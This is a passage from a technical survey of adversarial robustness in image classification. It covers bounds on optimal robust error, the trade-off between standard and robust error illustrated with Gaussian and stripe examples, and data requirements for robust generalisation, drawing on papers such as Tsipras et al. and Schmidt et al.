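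Pydi and Jog also proved that the optimum is 50%, no better than guessing, exactly when some coupling keeps every pair within $2\varepsilon$. Suppose class 1 always produces the input 0, and class 0 produces inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The point at 0 conflicts with all inputs up to $2\varepsilon$, so $R^* = \varepsilon$ until it reaches 50% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. (Their paper gives 3/8 for this example at $\varepsilon = 3/4$, but by their own theorem the value is 1/2.)

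### More than two classes

With three or more classes, counting overlapping pairs may not be enough to find the lowest robust error. Suppose one example from each of three classes lies at each corner of a triangle with sides of 1.9, and $\varepsilon = 1$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. Every two of the balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around the examples overlap, but no point lies in all three. A deterministic classifier can be correct throughout only one of the balls, so its robust error is at least 2/3. A classifier that chooses with equal probability between the two possible classes in each overlap has a robust error of 1/2, provided that the attacker cannot predict its choices. If the sides shrink to 1.7, all three balls share a point, and even a randomized classifier has a robust error of at least 2/3.

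Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, turned this into a general method. Let $p_v$ be the probability of example $v$, and let $q_v$ be the probability that the classifier answers correctly at the worst point in its ball. If several examples from different classes have balls that share a point, their values of $q_v$ can add up to at most 1, because the classifier's answer probabilities at that point do. The optimum is then the solution of a linear program:

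$$1 - R^* = \max_q \sum_v p_v q_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v \in e} q_v \leq 1 \ \text{for every conflicting set } e.$$

With two classes, random answers bring no advantage, and the program reduces to the pairing result.

With ten classes, up to ten examples can conflict at once, and there are too many of these conflicts to list. Dai and colleagues therefore kept only the smaller conflicts, which gives a lower bound on the optimum. The larger ones seem to matter little in practice. On CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ radius of 3, they found 3 million three-way and 10 million four-way conflicts, and adding these did not change the bound. At small radii, the lower bound was also close to an upper bound for classifiers with fixed answers.

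### Values for MNIST and CIFAR-10

Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the minimum robust error for two classes at a time, using 2,000 training images from each class. They used the digits 3 and 7 from MNIST, and cats and horses from CIFAR-10. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the classes were too far apart for the minimum to be informative. Under $\ell_2$ attacks, adversarially trained networks had higher error than the minimum on the same images, and the gap grew with the radius, especially on CIFAR-10. Training stopped converging beyond a radius of 3.8 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, even though the minimum reaches 50% at a much larger radius on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

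With all ten classes, Dai and colleagues found an optimum of zero at radii where the best certified models had large errors:

| Dataset | $\ell_2$ radius | Optimal robust error on the training images | Error of the best certified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0 | 27% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0 | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0 | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0 | 80% |

The lowest possible robust error on these CIFAR-10 images must also be zero at the usual $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, because no perturbation within that radius has an $\ell_2$ length above 1.74.

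These zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because they describe a finite set of images. A fixed classifier's robust error on a random sample is, on average, its true robust error, but the calculation picks the best classifier for each sample, so its result is too low on average and can be far too low in many dimensions. For example, if random points on Gilmer and colleagues' inner sphere were labeled by coin tosses, no classifier could have a true error below 50%. Yet the closest two of their 10,000 points were 1.25 apart, so at a radius of 0.6 there would be no conflicts and the calculation would return zero.

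The calculation shows that some function classifies all the training images robustly, so when a network cannot fit them, the cause is its design or its training. Dai and colleagues trained a network with TRADES on 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships. At a radius where the lowest possible robust error was close to zero, the network's error under attack was still about 60%, compared with 67% for always giving the same answer.

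### Limits from overlapping classes

Estimating the lowest robust error possible on a data distribution requires estimating how much its classes overlap. Zhang and Sun (2024) attempted this in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* and concluded that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49% at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255.

Their first step, which is sound, is to blur the distribution by spreading each input's probability evenly over its ball. They prove that this never lowers the Bayes error. The blurred Bayes error is a lower bound on $R^*$, since an attacker can always choose a random point in the ball, and no classifier can beat the Bayes error on the resulting inputs. For Moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents with known densities, blurring at a radius of 0.15 raises the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%. A network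 trained for certification reached a certified accuracy of 84.24%, so the optimal robust error is between 9.24% and about 15.8%.

The 67.49% figure also depends on an unsound step. Zhang and Sun find the best classifier for the blurred distribution, then count every blurred input close to its boundary as an error. This moves each input twice, once by blurring it and again by allowing a perturbation across the boundary. Suppose two equally common classes each have a single possible input, and the two inputs are $2.5\varepsilon$ apart. A threshold halfway between them is $1.25\varepsilon$ from each, so the optimal robust error is zero, but Zhang and Sun's formula gives 25%.

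The estimate of overlap is also doubtful. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump around every training image and adds up the bumps in each class. Depending on the width of the bumps, any two classes can overlap or be almost separate. A few thousand images per class in 3072 dimensions lie too far apart to determine the right width, so the estimated overlap may depend more on the chosen width than on the photographs. Zhang and Sun also estimate ordinary Bayes errors of between 3.1% and 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. That is too high for CIFAR-10, where the best undefended model in Bunzel's comparison has an error of about 0.5%.

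Existing models also cast doubt on the limit. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) had already certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 test images at the same radius. Their classifier returns the answer a network gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the image, and each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being false. The excess over the 67.49% limit is small enough to be sampling error. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison exceeds the limit by more, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, four times the radius. Zhang and Sun's limit is meant to hold for every classifier, certified or not, so it could be correct only if AutoAttack had missed failures on at least 7.8% of the images.

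Zhang and Sun also derive a stricter limit, under which a classifier fails at any input whose label is at all uncertain. On the two Gaussian classes, every input could belong to either class, so this limit puts the unavoidable error at 100%, while a simple threshold has an error of 6.7%. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) applies the blurring approach to a weaker requirement, that the classifier be right on most of the ball rather than all of it. The resulting lower bound on error matches the one for full robustness at a much smaller radius.

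### Following or ignoring a thin strip

When classes overlap, the Bayes classifier's prediction may change many times over short distances, and an attacker can exploit each change. For example, suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the probability of label 1 is 55% in a strip of width 0.1 and 45% elsewhere.

A classifier that ignores the strip and always answers 0 is wrong on 55% of the inputs there instead of 45%, which adds $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$ to its error. A classifier that follows the strip has the lowest possible standard error, but its answer changes at both edges, so the attacker can force a mistake on every input within $\varepsilon$ of an edge. These inputs cover a total width of $4\varepsilon$, and the error on them rises from 45% to 100%, which adds $4\varepsilon \times 0.55 = 2.2\varepsilon$. Ignoring the strip therefore gives a lower robust error once $\varepsilon$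 exceeds about 0.0045.

Zhang, Peng and Yang proved a general version of this choice. It depends on the smoothness $\beta$ of the label probability $\eta$. For $\beta$ up to 1, $\eta$ can change by at most a constant times $h^\beta$ over a distance $h$, and higher values also restrict how fast its slope changes. In a strip of width $h$, $\eta$ may therefore rise above one half by only about $h^\beta$. Ignoring such a strip costs about $h^\beta \times h = h^{\beta+1}$ and following it costs about $\varepsilon$, so every classifier pays at least a constant times

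$$\min\{h^{\beta+1},\, \varepsilon\}$$

for each strip. The two costs are equal at a width of $\varepsilon^{1/(\beta+1)}$. With $\beta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 0.1, ten times the attack radius.

The total cost also depends on how many strips there can be. Zhang, Peng and Yang assume that the probability of drawing an input with $\eta$ within $t$ of one half is at most a constant times $t^\alpha$, so a larger $\alpha$ means fewer ambiguous inputs. This leaves room for about $h^{\alpha\beta - 1}$ strips of width $h$ if $\alpha\beta < 1$. Multiplying that number by $\varepsilon$ at the width where the two costs are equal gives the first line of their result. For the least favourable distribution that meets their conditions, the smallest possible value of $R^* - E^*$ is, up to a constant factor,

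$$
\begin{cases}
\varepsilon^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)} & \text{if } \alpha\beta < 1,\\
\varepsilon\,(1 + \log(1/\varepsilon)) & \text{if } \alpha\beta = 1 \text{ and } \beta > 1,\\
\varepsilon & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

In the last case, a single boundary is enough to produce the added error. In the middle case, strips of each width add about $\varepsilon$, and the logarithm comes from the number of different widths. If $\eta$ is smoother in some directions than in others, $\beta$ is its smoothness in the roughest direction, and extra smoothness in other directions does not help.

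When there are many thin strips, shrinking the attack radius reduces the unavoidable error caused by the attack less than proportionally. With $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/2$, this error is proportional to $\varepsilon^{3/4}$, so a radius 100 times smaller reduces it only about 32-fold. More training data cannot lower it, since the result holds even for a classifier designed with full knowledge of the distribution. The result gives no figure for CIFAR-10, because the proof assumes that inputs fill the whole unit cube, with a density above some positive minimum everywhere, whereas photographs occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible images.

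## When lowering robust error raises standard error

Standard error and robust error conflict if no single classifier attains both the lowest standard error, $E^*$, and the lowest robust error, $R^*$. Both minima are over all possible classifiers, with the data distribution known exactly, so neither scarce data nor poor training can explain the conflict.

If a Bayes classifier gives the same answer throughout the $\varepsilon$-ball around every input that can occur, its robust error equals its standard error, $E^*$, and no classifier can do better on either. Minimizing robust error can therefore conflict with minimizing standard error only if the best answer changes within $\varepsilon$ of some inputs. Even then, a classifier that reaches the minimum robust error, $R^*$, has a standard error at most $R^* - E^*$ above the minimum, because a classifier's standard error never exceeds its robust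 error.

A change in the best answer between nearby inputs does not by itself create a tradeoff between robust and standard error. For the two equally common Gaussian classes described earlier, the same threshold minimizes both.

### Stripes narrower than the attack

Zhang and colleagues give the simplest example. They spread inputs evenly between 0 and 1 and divide the line into stripes of width $\varepsilon$ whose true labels alternate between 0 and 1. The Bayes classifier labels every stripe correctly, so its standard error is 0, but its robust error is 1 because a perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$ can move any input into a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always answers 1 has a standard error of 1/2, and its robust error is also 1/2 because perturbations can't change its answer.

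| Classifier | Standard error | Robust error | Error-region risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stripes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always answers 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

No classifier has a robust error below 1/2 here. Each input in a 0-stripe is paired with an input exactly $\varepsilon$ away in the next 1-stripe, and the attacker can move both to the same point, so every classifier fails on at least one of the two.

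The last column shows why the example has little bearing on perturbations that don't change the true label. Every successful attack on the Bayes classifier moves the input into a stripe where the classifier's new answer is correct. The ranking therefore reverses under the error-region definition. Liu likewise links the existence of trade-offs to whether perturbations change the true class.

The conflict also disappears when the stripes' width $w$ is at least $4\varepsilon$. Pair each input within $2\varepsilon$ to the left of an edge with the input $2\varepsilon$ to its right. Every classifier fails on at least one input in each pair, which amounts to a total width of at least $2\varepsilon$ per edge. Pairs at different edges do not overlap when $w \geq 4\varepsilon$, so this bound holds at every edge at once. The Bayes classifier fails on exactly $2\varepsilon$ per edge, so it has the lowest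 possible robust error as well as the lowest standard error.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that looks more like a real classification task. The label $y$ is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability. One reliable feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak. Each is an independent normal variable with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

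With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time, and the classifier with the lowest standard error will use it.

Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$. Subtracting $0.06y$ from each weak feature moves its mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, so the average has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time. The reliable feature is $+1$ or $-1$, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

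Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier, however complex, escapes the choice between the two kinds of feature. If its standard error is $\delta$, its robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For $p = 0.95$, this bound is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The proof considers only the attack above, which makes the weak features look exactly as they would under the opposite label. Let $a$ be the probability that the classifier answers against the weak features when the reliable feature agrees with them, and $b$ the probability that it does so when the reliable feature disagrees (both averaged over the two labels). On unchanged inputs, the weak features come from the distribution of the true label, so answering against them is a mistake. The reliable feature agrees with them with probability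 $p$, which gives

$$\delta = pa + (1-p)b.$$

Under the attack, the weak features indicate the wrong label, so answering against them is correct. The reliable feature now *disagrees* with them with probability $p$, and the accuracy is

$$(1-p)a + pb.$$

Multiplying $\delta$ by $p/(1-p)$ turns its second term into $pb$ and, since $p$ is at least one half, its first into at least $(1-p)a$. The accuracy under attack is therefore at most $\delta p/(1-p)$.

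The factor of 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. The reliable feature disagrees with the weak ones on 5% of ordinary inputs, where the weak ones are right, and on 95% of attacked inputs, where the reliable one is right. Because the classifier cannot distinguish the two cases, each percentage point of standard error it incurs by following the reliable feature when they disagree can add at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier can nearly reach this limit by choosing at random for each input, using the reliable feature with probability 0.2 and the average of the weak ones otherwise. Its standard error is then 1.1% and its robust accuracy about 19%, provided the attacker cannot see the random choice.

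Unlimited data would not remove the conflict, since the argument already assumes a known distribution. But the conflict does depend on the reliable feature's accuracy and the attacker's radius. If the reliable feature were always right, a classifier could use it alone and have zero standard error and zero robust error. If the radius were 0.015 instead of 0.06, averaging the weak features would still give 93.3% accuracy under attack.

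It is less clear whether the attack preserves the true label. Without knowing of any attack, the Bayes classifier would almost always be right to give a perturbed input the opposite label, because nearly all natural inputs that look like it have that label. In that respect the example resembles the stripes. Under Suggala and colleagues' definition, with the Bayes classifier as the reference, the classifier's changed answer would not count as an error. Tsipras and colleagues instead have in mind as the reference a person who sees only the reliable feature and for whom the label has not changed.

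"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" looked for the same pattern in real data by training linear classifiers to tell the digits 5 and 7 apart in MNIST. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding weaker pixels raised standard accuracy but lowered robustness. These results support the mechanism for linear classifiers on one pair of digits, but they do not show that every accurate classifier of photographs must depend on weak features.

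### Rare classes and uneven spread

Lowering robust error can also raise standard error when the data come from two Gaussian classes and one is rarer than the other. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) worked out exactly which classifiers are best in this case. Suppose that 10% of inputs are positive, with mean $+1$, and 90% are negative, with mean $-1$. Both classes have a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker's radius is 0.5.

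Without an attacker, the best threshold is the point where the two classes are equally likely. The evidence for "positive" grows with $x$ and balances the 9-to-1 odds against it at $x = \frac{1}{2}\ln 9 \approx 1.10$. The attacker does best by shifting each class towards the other by 0.5, which moves the means to $\pm 0.5$. The classes are then half as far apart, so the same $x$ provides half as much evidence and the best threshold doubles to $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$.

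| Classifier | Standard error | Robust error | Positives found without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 1.10 | 7.0% | 12.2% | 46% |
| Threshold 1.50 | 7.5% | 10.5% | 31% |
| Threshold 2.20 | 8.9% | 9.9% | 12% |
| Always negative | 10% | 10% | 0% |

The increase in standard error comes entirely from the rare class. The classifier with the lowest robust error finds only 12% of positives and does barely better than one that never answers "positive". However, standard error changes little near its minimum, so raising the threshold from 1.10 to 1.50 adds only half a point to it and takes 1.7 points off the robust error.

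A more complicated classifier cannot improve on these thresholds in both standard and robust error. Given any classifier, we can replace the set of inputs it calls negative with a half-line that has the same probability under the positive class. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, enlarging the half-line by $\varepsilon$ adds no more probability than enlarging the original set would, so attacks on inputs from the positive class succeed no more often than before. We can do the same for the inputs it calls positive, using the negative class. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on how best to distinguish two distributions, implies that the two half-lines together cover the whole line. Any threshold in their overlap gives a classifier whose standard and robust errors are both no higher than the original's. The thresholds between 1.10 and 2.20 are therefore the best compromises.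 Dobriban and colleagues show that the same holds in any number of dimensions under the $\ell_2$ norm.

With equally common classes, the odds are even and both thresholds are zero, so the conflict vanishes. This result requires the same spread in every direction. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, treats balanced classes whose coordinates have different variances. If coordinate $i$ has mean $\pm\mu_i$ and variance $\lambda_i$, the classifier with the lowest robust error gives it a weight of

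$$\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i + \tau},$$

where $\tau$ is zero without an attacker and grows with the radius. Standard classification therefore favours precise coordinates, even those with small means, while a large $\tau$ makes the variances almost irrelevant.

Suppose the first coordinate has means $\pm 2$ and standard deviation 2, and the second has means $\pm 0.5$ and standard deviation 0.25. The second is more informative, but an attacker with an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 can cancel its mean. Minimizing standard error gives a standard error of 1.3% and a robust error of 32.9%, while minimizing robust error gives 7.4% and 18.1%. The conflict is larger here than in the class-imbalance example, even though both classes are equally common. According to Kumano, it arises whenever the difference between the class means has nonzero components along directions with different variances.

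Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, lowering robust error can raise standard error even when the variances are equal. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) shows that the best attack on two Gaussian classes again amounts to shifting their means. If the coordinates are independent with equal variances, the attack reduces the magnitude of each mean by $\varepsilon$, or to zero if it is no larger than $\varepsilon$, so the robust-optimal classifier ignores the coordinates whose means become zero. Take one coordinate with means $\pm 2$, a hundred with means $\pm 0.2$, standard deviations of 1 and a radius of 0.2. Using all 101 coordinates gives a standard error of 0.2% and a robust error of 10.2%, while using only the first gives 2.3% and 3.6%. This is a variant of the example from Tsipras and colleagues in which the reliable feature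 is Gaussian.

Adding a third class can sharpen the conflict. Dobriban and colleagues consider Gaussian classes centred at $-\mu$, 0 and $\mu$, which make up 35%, 30% and 35% of inputs. The Bayes classifier assigns an interval around 0 to the middle class. With $\mu = 1$, a standard deviation of 1 and a perturbation radius of 0.5, this interval is so narrow that an attacker can push any input out of it. Never predicting the middle class raises the standard error from 39.8% to 41.1% but lowers the robust error from 60.7% to 51.6%. As the radius or the class frequencies change, the best robust classifier can switch abruptly from including a class to dropping it, which never happens with two classes.

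### Distances between photographs

All these conflicts require inputs from different classes to be close together. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that photographs from different classes are not close enough. In four image datasets, they measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different recorded label. Two images can conflict only if they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart.

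| Dataset | $2\varepsilon$ | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

(Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad ones. The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 training images, a duplicate with conflicting labels and a very noisy picture among them, and the researchers found similar exceptions in Restricted ImageNet.)

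They also proved that separation of this kind is enough for a perfect classifier. Suppose that every possible input of one class is at least $2r$ from every possible input of another. For each class $i$, let $f_i(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest possible input of that class, divided by $r$, and let the classifier choose the class with the smallest value. For an unchanged input of class $y$, $f_y$ is 0 and all the other values are at least 2. Moving the input by less than $r$ changes each value by less than 1, so $f_y$ stays below 1 and the others stay above 1. The classifier's answer therefore never changes, and both errors are zero. Near any possible input, the values of $f$ also change by at most $1/r$ per unit of distance, so a robust classifier does not need an erratic boundary.

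The theorem is sound, but the measurements do not establish its premise, which concerns all the images the distribution can produce. The table covers only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this difference and argue that if close pairs exist, they are too rare to appear in the test sets, so one can still expect high accuracy and robustness on those sets.

That argument fails in high dimensions, as the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues shows. If we draw 50,000 examples from it with the numbers used above, every two with opposite labels will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features, each of which has a standard deviation of 1. The closest pair is thus more than 30 times as far apart as $2\varepsilon$, which is 0.12. This distribution passes the distance test by a much wider margin than CIFAR-10 does, but no classifier on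 it can have both 99% standard accuracy and more than 19% robust accuracy. Random examples are rarely close together in so many dimensions, even when each one is surrounded by possible inputs of the other class.

The distances, like the zero values that Dai and colleagues calculated, show only that some function classifies all the images in these datasets correctly and robustly. They do not show that a rule chosen without knowing the test labels can do so. Prach and Lampert (2024) prove with an example in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that a perfectly robust classifier can exist yet be impossible to learn from any feasible amount of data.

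Human vision is better evidence that the classes are separate. Prach and Lampert point out that people are usually both accurate and unaffected by small perturbations. If so, people are a classifier whose robust error equals its standard error, and $R^*$ can be no higher than their error rate. The unavoidable loss of standard accuracy is then at most the gap between people's error rate and the Bayes error. Tsipras and colleagues note that models are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. Lowering robust error could still raise standard error on those benchmarks, but only by reducing the accuracy that models have beyond people's.

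### How far the best boundary moves

If the classes do overlap, the conflict need not be large. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds the distance between the decision boundaries of the Bayes classifier and a classifier with the lowest robust error. Within any bounded region, this distance is at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if it has corners. These bounds hold when the two classes have continuous densities, at least one of which is positive at every point, and the difference between the densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary.

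The class-imbalance example fits the smooth case. Its robust-optimal threshold is $1.10/(1-\varepsilon)$, so for small radii it moves by about $1.1\varepsilon$. The square root comes from corners in the boundary. In two dimensions, cutting off a corner at distance $s$ shortens the boundary by roughly $s$, which lowers robust error by about $\varepsilon s$. It also misclassifies an area of about $s^2$ in which each input adds about $s$ to the error, for a total of about $s^3$. The cut therefore reduces robust error overall as long as $\varepsilon s$ exceeds $s^3$, which holds up to about $s = \sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

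Morris and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean this distance rather than the share of correct answers, but their result also limits the standard error. If the boundary moves by $s$, the classifier changes its answer only in a band of about that width. Inputs in the band are almost equally likely to belong to either class, so the change adds at most about $s$ to the error on each of them. The total increase in standard error is therefore of order $s^2$, which is of order $\varepsilon^2$ for a smooth boundary. In the class-imbalance example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, switching to the robust-optimal threshold raises the standard error by only 0.05 percentage points and lowers the robust error by about 0.06 points.

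Earlier work by two of the researchers gave a bound of order $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$ in $d$ dimensions, which for images is close to 1 at any realistic radius. The exponents in the new bounds do not depend on the dimension, but the constants do, typically polynomially. For a smooth boundary, the constant can grow in proportion to $d$, so the theorem gives no useful bound for CIFAR-10.

Morris and colleagues attribute earlier conflicts between robust and standard error to classifiers that are too simple. They describe the result of Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers, but its proof covers every classifier. The two results are instead compatible because Morris and colleagues fix a distribution, and their bound describes what happens as the perturbation radius shrinks, whereas Tsipras and colleagues start with a radius and choose a distribution whose weak features are just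 small enough for perturbations of that size to reverse.

### The trade-off under a budget

Zhang, Peng and Yang also let the distribution depend on the radius, and they calculate how much robustness a classifier can gain, in the worst case, by giving up a given amount of accuracy. They again use the setting with many thin strips, each of which a classifier can follow or ignore. They require the excess standard error $E - E^*$ to be at most $b$ and find the smallest possible excess robust error $R - E^*$.

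The budget determines how wide a strip the classifier can afford to ignore. With smoothness $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/2$, there are about $h^{-1/2}$ strips of width $h$, and ignoring each costs about $h^2$. The total is $h^{3/2}$, so a budget of $b$ pays for strips up to a width of $b^{2/3}$. A classifier that follows strips of this width exposes about $\varepsilon$ for each of them, which comes to $\varepsilon b^{-1/3}$ altogether. For a radius of 0.01, and leaving out constant factors, this gives:

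| Budget for excess standard error | Excess robust error |
|---|---|
| 0.001 or less | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.046 |
| 0.032 or more | 0.032 |

When the budget is below the first value, the strips it allows the classifier to ignore are narrower than the radius, and ignoring them barely lowers robust error. Above the last value, ignoring wider strips would add more robust error than following them. Between the two, making the budget eight times as large halves the excess robust error. The same pattern, level at both ends and falling in between, appeared in a simulation with 3,000 training examples.

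With finite data, the budget cannot be smaller than the unavoidable estimation error. Even then, over a range of radii, a method that attains the best worst-case rate for standard error cannot attain the best rate for robust error. One example is in one dimension, with the same $\beta$ and $\alpha$, $n$ examples and a radius of $n^{-1/2}$. There, the best excess robust error shrinks like $n^{-3/8}$ without a budget, but like $n^{-1/3}$ for a method that keeps the best standard rate. The ratio between them, $n^{1/24}$, grows so slowly that it reaches 2 only at about 17 million examples.

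These rates seem at odds with the $\varepsilon^2$ that follows from the work of Morris and colleagues, since here a classifier must accept an excess standard error of order $\varepsilon^{3/4}$ to get the full reduction in robust error. The $\varepsilon^2$ rate applies to one fixed distribution with a smooth boundary, where a small enough radius is far smaller than any strip and the two errors barely conflict. Zhang, Peng and Yang instead consider the least favourable distribution for each radius, which always has strips of a width that makes the errors conflict. Which case resembles photographs depends on how finely their classes interleave at a scale of 8/255, which none of these theorems determine.

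### Accuracy among stable classifiers

Another option is to compare a classifier only with stable ones. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) does this for standard Gaussian inputs, with no assumption about the labels. In the paper, a classifier has boundary profile $K$ if its instability at every $\ell_2$ radius $r$ is at most $Kr$. A single halfspace has a profile of about 0.8. For an intersection of $m$ halfspaces, $K$ grows only like $\sqrt{\log m}$, so quite complicated shapes can count as stable.

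Let $\mathrm{opt}_K$ be the lowest standard error of any classifier with profile $K$. Their algorithm finds a classifier with standard error at most $\mathrm{opt}_K$ plus a chosen tolerance, and instability at radius $r$ at most a constant times $Kr$. Since $R \leq E + S$, setting the tolerance to $Kr$ gives a robust error of at most $\mathrm{opt}_K$ plus a constant times $Kr$.

Older algorithms could match $\mathrm{opt}_K$ but not the stability. They fit a polynomial to the labels and classify by its sign, which can change near a large share of inputs. Penalising this directly would require computing the polynomial's highest and lowest values in the ball around each input, which is NP-hard. Lange and colleagues instead add a variable for distance to the polynomial. A constraint on its slopes ensures that, after some smoothing, its values at distances $r$ and $-r$ are upper and lower bounds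 on the polynomial's values in the ball. The algorithm keeps these bounds close together on average, then picks a random cutoff to turn the polynomial into a classifier.

Within this class, then, nearly optimal accuracy does not require an unstable classifier. But the guarantee is only as good as $\mathrm{opt}_K$. In the earlier example where the true label is the sign of a product of 100 coordinates, the perfect classifier is too unstable to belong to the class with $K$ near 1, and every classifier in that class must make mistakes. The guarantee is also too loose to reveal conflicts like the one with unequal class frequencies, where the two optimal thresholds differ by only 2.3 points in robust error at a radius of 0.5.

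The algorithm is far too slow to be practical. It needs about $d^{1/r^2}$ steps to reach the bound on robust error, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. For a radius of $r = 0.1$ in $d = 3072$ dimensions, that is on the order of $3072^{100}$ steps.

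## The effect of limited and mislabelled training data

The conflicts described so far persist even when the learner knows the data distribution. In practice, a learner has only a finite training set, and some of its labels are wrong. Both problems can produce a trade-off between standard and adversarial error in trained models, even when an ideal classifier would have almost no error of either kind.

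### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two equally common Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions, with means $\theta$ and $-\theta$. The vector $\theta$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, so its coordinates are typically of size 1. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation $\sigma$, which is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$. The learner doesn't know $\theta$ but can estimate it with $w$, the average of the training examples after flipping the sign of those from the negative class. It then classifies a new input $x$ by the sign of $w \cdot x$.

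When $d = 10{,}000$, $\sigma = 6$, and each coordinate of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$, one training example gives very little information about any single coordinate, because the noise is six times as large as the signal. But the score $w \cdot x$ adds up all 10,000 coordinates. The signal contributes about 10,000 to the score and the noise has a standard deviation of about 3,650, so the classifier is wrong on about 0.3% of inputs.

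An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $\varepsilon$ can lower the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. After one example the weights are mostly noise, with an average size of 4.85 instead of 1. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$ the attacker can therefore take about 12,100 off a score that averages 10,000. Against the true $\theta$ the same attacker could take off only 2,500, and both errors would be practically zero. More examples shrink the noise in the weights:

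| Training examples | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 72% |
| 2 | under 0.01% | 31% |
| 3 | under 0.01% | 10% |
| 5 | under 0.01% | 0.6% |

In general, averaging achieves a low robust error with $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, up to a constant factor. This expression equals 6.25 in this case and is ten times as large if $d$ is 100 times larger, while one example is still enough for a low standard error.

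A different learning algorithm cannot do much better. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learner has a robust error of nearly 50% when trained on fewer than a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples. In their proof, $\theta$ is random, and the attacker computes the best estimate of $\theta$ from the training set. With few examples, every coordinate of this estimate is smaller than $\varepsilon$. The attacker can therefore subtract the whole estimate from positive inputs and add it to negative ones, so the training set no longer helps to tell the two classes apart.

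The need for more data depends on the distribution. If every coordinate of the input is $+1$ or $-1$, an attacker with a radius below 1 cannot change any signs, so rounding each coordinate back to $\pm 1$ undoes the attack and one example is again enough. Linear classifiers cannot round, and they still need many examples. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of images that networks needed, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

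Schmidt and colleagues also trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10. Under attack, it classified almost all of the training images correctly but only 47% of the test images, although its standard accuracy was about 87%. Its robust error on the test set therefore came mainly from a failure to generalise. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, standard accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

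### Correct extra examples that raise the standard error

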